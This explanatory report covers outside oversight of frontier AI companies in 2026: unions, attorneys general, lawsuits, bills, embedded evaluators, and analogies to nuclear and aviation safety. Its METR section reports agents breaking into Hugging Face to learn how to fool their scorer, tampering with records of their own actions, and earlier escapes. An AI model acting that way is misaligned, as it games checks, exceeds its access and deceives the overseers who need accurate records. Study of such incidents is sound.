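
### A union at Google DeepMind

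Some of the staff who stayed are trying to form a union, which could give them more lasting power than a petition. On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked a government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to confirm that they had enough support among Google DeepMind's UK staff to trigger a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, a union official complained that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

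A new British law has made organising easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces. Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Here outsiders strengthened insiders, since legislators gave staff an opportunity that Google had not offered them before.

The vote had not taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the union would represent 1,200 people. Bot Mutiny gave the figure as about 1,000. The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work that would help armies automate killing. This right would protect individual employees, but Google could still give the work to someone else or move it to another country. The right would also be hard to win, because British law normally requires an employer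 that is forced to recognise a union to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays.

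## What can outsiders make companies do?

Outsiders with legal power can force a company to act. Parliament changed the law in a way that gave Google DeepMind's staff a better chance of forming a union, and Google could not veto it. A prosecutor can block a restructuring, a court can award damages, and a legislature can ban a product. But these outsiders usually act late, because they rarely know what is happening inside a company until something goes wrong. In autumn 2026 several frontier developers promised to let some outsiders see almost as much as employees do.

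### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a state's attorney general can go to court to defend a charity's purpose on behalf of the public. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, therefore had a say in its plans. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business and the nonprofit become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but lost control of safety decisions.

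In April 2025 more than 30 people asked attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California to stop the plan. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025). Earlier that month, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Twelve days after the open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

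Jennings had opened her review six months before the letter, and a coalition of nonprofits and labour groups had petitioned Bonta two weeks before it, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter was decisive. OpenAI disputed the petition in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who have reason to claim the credit. The former employees probably strengthened the case, since they could describe the promises that had persuaded them to join. OpenAI's spokesperson said some of them now worked at Anthropic, but the letter's organisers said none of the former staff who signed it did.

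The attorneys general also had a strong bargaining position. Goldman reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment, so even a delay in court would have been expensive.

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for conditions. Besides the rule that directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

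- The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or in who controls the company. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

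The April letter listed six safeguards that OpenAI's original restructuring plan endangered, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letter, later compared the plan with the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
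| Attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public | Not over the company's business | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers |
| A cap on investors' profits | Dropped | Dropped |
| A board with a majority of independent directors | Not required | Required, but the board decides who is independent |
| The nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | No | No |
| A promise to stop competing and help a safer project that is close to building such AI first | Not mentioned | Kept as a principle, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

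The committee's power to halt a release has had some effect. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally asked to delay two models, that its questions had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. But the committee already had this power in September 2024, so the attorneys general preserved it rather than created it. California's officials can also read the unpublished contract that defines the committee's powers.

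Their biggest limitation is that they had this power only because OpenAI was a charity. Meta and Google were never charities, so no attorney general could have demanded the same of them. Enforcement also depends on information. The memorandum allows California to take a dispute to court but doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report a failed safety test. Nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had known about the earlier escapes.

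The deal may even encourage hasty releases. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaign fears this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

### A lawsuit and a new safeguard

Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, and that threat may lead it to change a product. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They said the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

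On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company said it would soon introduce parental controls, and did so on 29 September. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

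OpenAI had probably started planning the controls before the lawsuit, since its post described them on the day the suit was filed. The lawsuit and the publicity around it probably sped up the release, but an outsider can't separate their effect from that of other pressures on the company. In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about young users' safety, the Federal Trade Commission ordered it and other chatbot companies to hand over information, and Adam's father testified in the Senate.

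The Raines could sue because they had lost their son. American courts normally require an injury that has already happened or is about to happen, so nobody can sue over an engineer's fear that next year's model will escape. Companies can also settle before a trial. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, another chatbot company, agreed to settle lawsuits from several families, so no jury would examine the evidence.

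### The bills before Congress

Legislators can act before anyone is harmed. The three main bills that Hashim and colleagues identified would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous AI models. The bills differ in how closely the government would supervise developers.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, relied on audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's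 position could sue more easily. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a developer could train and release several more models in that time.

So far, state laws have had more effect on companies than Congress has. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* because California and the European Union required one. Members of Congress have mostly asked questions. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

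The main objection to federal bills is that they would slow American companies down. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and that China would do nothing to hinder AI. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Solender pointed out, so a minority can block them.

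Even people who want regulation have opposed some of the bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have fined developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said this would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against such a ban on state laws.

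By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. The campaigners may have contributed to this, although the summer's break-ins had also made weak rules harder to defend. The concession may lose votes, because a single national rule had been one of the bills' main benefits for companies and their allies.

Congress also has a poor record of regulating technology. ABC News noted that Congress had done little with a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and that a bill on children's online safety had repeatedly stalled.

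### The statement on Anthropic

Campaigners have to persuade someone else to use power on their behalf. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

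The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. According to The Next Web, they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People with such different aims probably signed for different reasons. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop, while an accelerationist may just think its warnings are hypocritical. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people want Anthropic to slow down.

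Anthropic had already explained in February why it dropped the promise. The organisers' statement came out as the company was preparing to list its shares, so it could influence investors, but early December was too soon to judge its effect. The organisers had a harder task than the people who wrote to the attorneys general in 2025, because those officials could have taken OpenAI to court, while no comparable official has to approve Anthropic's safety policy.

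### METR's inquiry into the breach

Outsiders would use these powers better if they knew more about what happens inside the companies. METR showed in early 2026 that access could help, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information about how they used AI internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. METR published the report in May, about two months before the Hugging Face breach, but foresaw the danger only in general terms.

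After the breach, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. Under METR's usual policy they took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

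The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from using.

OpenAI first gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, the company gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a broader search. To check whether they now had most of the relevant activity, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each one in the transcripts. They concluded that only a small part of the relevant activity was missing.

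The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer that marked their hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, so cheating was the only way to pass. Some also tampered with the record of their own actions. The investigators found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, all on a small scale. The true share is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about.

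The investigators could not read so many long transcripts themselves, so they used AI models for most of the analysis, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warned that the models had much worse judgement than human researchers and produced work that was hard to check. They also cautioned that relying on OpenAI's credits could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026).

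OpenAI also limited the questions, agreeing to seven that covered which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions. The investigators did not examine three things a regulator would probably have wanted to know: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

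### The promise of employee-like access

METR's inquiry began only after the damage was done. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company while it builds its models, might have noticed the message board in May.

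In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought this required in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should have full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, do no other significant business with the company, and tell the public what access they had.

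Anthropic started giving a METR team such access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture may be able to keep its evaluators separate from its sales staff, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other business.

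OpenAI's version is more limited. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, with access only to agreed areas. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

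Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a manager cancelled a safety test. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the evaluator finds no record, the public will learn only that the company declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also keeps the public from learning facts that employees are often best placed to provide.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the four organisations OpenAI had chosen and considered their projects valuable, but argued that the terms fell short of what Sam Altman had promised in September. The four projects differ in how independent they are. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

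GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that companies set up clear ways to escalate urgent findings. If nothing follows a four-month project, a company could change its monitoring the week after the evaluators leave, and no evaluator would be there to assess the change. But even temporary access can improve safety. Later in 2026, outside researchers tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

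### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept outside inspectors permanently stationed at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Federal regulations give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors move to another plant after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they check.

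Outside regulators have a mixed record. Although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors stationed at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, it learned from a tip in March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Within about a week it ordered the plant to shut down, and the reactors did not start up again until 1989. No AI evaluator has that kind of power behind it.

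In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was still holding back the pressurised water. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the plant with plenty of access. An NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

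Serious incidents at American nuclear plants became much rarer after the 1980s. It is hard to know how much the inspectors contributed, because every plant had inspectors, so there was no comparison group. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the industry's other changes after Three Mile Island, when it improved its training and control rooms and created its own safety organisation.

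### Confidential reports from pilots

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects information from insiders without putting anyone inside a company. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline's crew.

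The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, although crimes and accidents don't qualify.

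Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since filed more than two million reports. NASA has used them to issue thousands of alerts about problems such as confusing charts and runway markings. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

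NASA can't order anyone to act on a warning. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had already reported close calls with helicopters near the airport through NASA's reporting system.

A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because perhaps only five engineers know about a particular training run, while thousands of pilots may fly the same route. The FAA's waiver is also a poor model for AI staff, who have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator.

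### Who pays, who publishes and who can end the access?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | OpenAI |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The NRC, mostly from fees it charges the industry | The NRC | The NRC or Congress |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The FAA | NASA | The agencies or Congress |

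An inspector can take money from an industry without becoming dependent on it. A nuclear plant pays its fees whatever the inspectors find, and it can't choose a more lenient agency. METR avoids fees from developers, but its inquiry at OpenAI depended on free computing from the company, which decided how much to provide. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the limit on how quickly METR could use its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If it had refused, the investigators would have read far less.

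A company's control over what outside reviewers publish can matter even when it changes very little of the text. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested the dangers of a model with downloadable weights, and recommended clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. METR compared OpenAI's published paper with a confidential draft to discuss how the company had followed up on that advice, but later removed the comparison at OpenAI's request. METR (2025) said its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost a detail that would have helped them judge the company's response.

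A company's power to end an evaluator's access probably matters most, because it affects what evaluators write before anyone censors them. If only five companies build the models an evaluator wants to study, losing access to one company means losing a fifth of what it studies. METR admitted to this kind of concern after an inquiry in which OpenAI had cooperated. The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, could add to that concern.

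The SAFE AI Act would weaken this incentive, because a developer could not drop a government evaluator by declining to renew its contract, whereas the White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. But government evaluators would depend on politicians for their budget and have the same shortage of qualified people that internal auditors face.
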